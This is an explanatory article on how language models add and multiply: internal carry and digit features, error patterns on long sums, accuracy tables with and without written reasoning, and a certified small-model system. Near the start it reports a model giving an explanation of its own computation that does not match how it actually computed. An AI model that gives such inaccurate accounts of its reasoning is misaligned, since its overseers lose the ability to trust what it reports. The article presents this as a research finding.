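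When the model was prompted to explain how it got the answer, its output described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation is therefore poor evidence of how the model computed the answer.

The stored fact also helps outside explicit sums, such as when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this fact with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of feature in single units of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including features for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum.

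The last-digit path would work for numbers of any length, but the rough-size path would not, because it has to be accurate to within 5. That is easy for sums near 100, but for a sum near ten million it would have to be accurate to one part in two million. A model that adds long numbers must therefore handle the middle digits and their carries with some mechanism that is absent from this example. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

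### A shared internal frame for numbers

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma4-12B-it represents an answer the same way when the problem is in text as when it is in a picture. For example, 17 + 35 in text and 91 − 39 in a picture both give 52. Using only numbers and answers between 0 and 99, they found 22 directions in the model's hidden state, out of 3,840, that largely control the answer. Applying the directions learned from text to images, or the reverse, recovered 53.2 per cent of the effect for the same operation. This rose to 91.4 per cent after a single rotation and rescaling, so the model arranges numbers in nearly the same way for both kinds of input, but at a different angle and scale.

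Gemma outputs its answer one digit at a time. Nine of the 22 directions determine the digit it is about to output, and the other 13 have almost no effect on that digit. But when two answers share their first digit, as 52 and 57 do, swapping the values in the 13 directions between them leaves the first digit unchanged and changes the second to that of the other answer in 77.6 per cent of cases. The model has therefore computed the second digit before it outputs the first.

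In this model, the reserve held a single digit. At finite precision, a fixed number of directions can store only finitely many values, so a model cannot hold answers of arbitrary length this way. The directions that best match the circles recovered only 23 per cent of the effect in this model, compared with 84 per cent in Llama3.1-8B. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds periodic structure in many language models, but a model can have this structure without depending on it.

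### Why carries go wrong

According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model that writes from left to right predicts each carry by rounding down a noisy estimate. The estimate for a column is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the tens column of 36 + 59, the estimate is 15/10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

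For the thousands column, the estimate is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 1 for 999 + 1 and 0.999 for 998 + 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of 1.5 is rounded down to the wrong digit less than once in a million times, but estimates of 1 and 0.999 are rounded wrongly about half the time. Each further 9 makes the gap between these two estimates ten times smaller, so a network that works this way needs more precision for longer runs of 9s.

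In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked large commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most errors were either a number shifted by a few places or a wrong carry next to a column that added up to 9 or 10. The carry errors looked largely independent, with a fixed chance p of occurring at each such column. If p were 1 per cent, all the carries would be right in about 83 per cent of random 100-digit sums, but in only about 15 per cent of random 1,000-digit sums.

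### Whether a sum is new to the model

Most developers do not publish their training data, which makes extrapolation hard to identify. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a large collection of text may contain most of them. The studies of mechanisms therefore mainly describe how models handle numbers of the sizes found in their training data.

A random sum of two 20-digit numbers is almost certainly new to a large language model, but it does not test extrapolation if the model has trained on other sums of that length. Cho and colleagues knew that their networks had never seen more than 30 digits when they tested them on 200. A correct 200-digit sum from a commercial model does not establish that the model extrapolated, because it may have trained on sums that long. A fall in accuracy at greater lengths is equally ambiguous, because longer sums take more steps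 and are probably rarer in the training data.

### Accuracy when the model answers at once

Even a large model makes errors when multiplying four-digit numbers without written steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on tasks that the models had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B reached 90.6 per cent accuracy on four-digit products when given ten solved examples. It got almost no answers right on problems with five to seven nested operations.

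Smaller models begin to fail on shorter numbers. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found that Gemma-4-E2B got 40 per cent of two-digit products right, 2.6 per cent of three-digit products, and 0.8 per cent when one number had three digits and the other four. Wrong answers from Qwen3.5-2B were off by 1.1 per cent on average, which is consistent with a fairly reliable path for estimating the answer's rough size. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent by chance. A circular representation of numbers with period 20 could explain this, because a number's position on the circle determines both its last digit and whether its tens digit is even. But Bolton and colleagues did not find this parity pattern in Llama or Gemma models, and they did not examine the internals of any model.

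### Accuracy with written reasoning or code

A model that writes out its steps uses the text as a scratchpad. Each new token takes another forward pass, so the limits on a single pass don't apply to the whole calculation. *Sketchpad* includes a comparison from 31 October 2026 in which models could use up to 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20 at each length.

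| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

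With written reasoning, the first four models in the table made no multiplication errors, even at 20 digits. However, 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 84 per cent, and random sums rarely contain the long chains of carries that cause most trouble.

The token limit caused many of the failures in the lower rows of the table, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within it and gave wrong sums in the same form as right ones. Their wrong answers differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits. A single wrong digit looks like an error in one column, and hundreds could result from dropping or repeating a digit while copying.

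A model that can run code does not have to do the addition itself. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short program in Python, which handles whole numbers of any length that fits in memory. Gemini was much more accurate on long sums than the other models, though it still made errors when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. Its scores date from 2025 and do not describe current systems, but newer models also have to call the tool and copy the numbers correctly, and copying gets harder as the numbers get longer.

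### Arithmetic errors and new mathematics

A system that fails on larger inputs can still find new results. Bolton and colleagues point out that AI systems that are unreliable at arithmetic have resolved conjectures of Paul Erdős and, in September 2026, produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

A system can find new proofs even if it cannot multiply long numbers in a single forward pass, because a proof can be new without containing any long numbers. A system that reasons at length can also try many approaches, discard those that fail, and use a program for calculations. Theorems about a single forward pass do not limit what such a system can discover, and its discoveries are not evidence that one pass can multiply 20-digit numbers.

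### Certified arithmetic with a small model

A model that is highly accurate when it writes out its reasoning may still get the next sum wrong. *Sketchpad* proves that, in general, no finite set of tests can rule this out if each step may read the earlier steps. The proof constructs a model with a small unwanted effect that grows with the amount of text already written, so the model passes every test up to any chosen length and then fails on a longer calculation.

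The Sketchpad system avoids this by hiding the earlier steps. A conventional program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, an image of three cells at a time. For addition, these hold the carry and the two digits of one column. The model outputs the result digit and the next carry, and the program writes them down and moves to the next column. The carry has two possible values and each digit has 11, counting a blank, which makes 242 possible views. Multiplication, subtraction and division bring the total to 2,446.

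If the model is right on all 2,446 views and the program is correct, the answers are right for numbers of every length. The original model was right on 12 views. After training on the tables, with 1.2 per cent more parameters, it was right on all of them on the laptop intended to run it. The correct output always scored at least 3.02 higher than any other, so rounding differences of up to 1.5 cannot change an answer. Sketchpad solved all 220 problems in the comparison, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217.

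This is exact arithmetic by a trained network, but it supports Rocha and colleagues more than the optimists. A person supplied the procedure, the layout and the correct table, and ordinary code could store the same 2,446 rows. The proof also assumes that the program carries out the school methods correctly, which *Sketchpad* tests but does not formally prove. A conversational version, which must determine what to calculate, set up the wrong calculation for about 7 per cent of new word problems.
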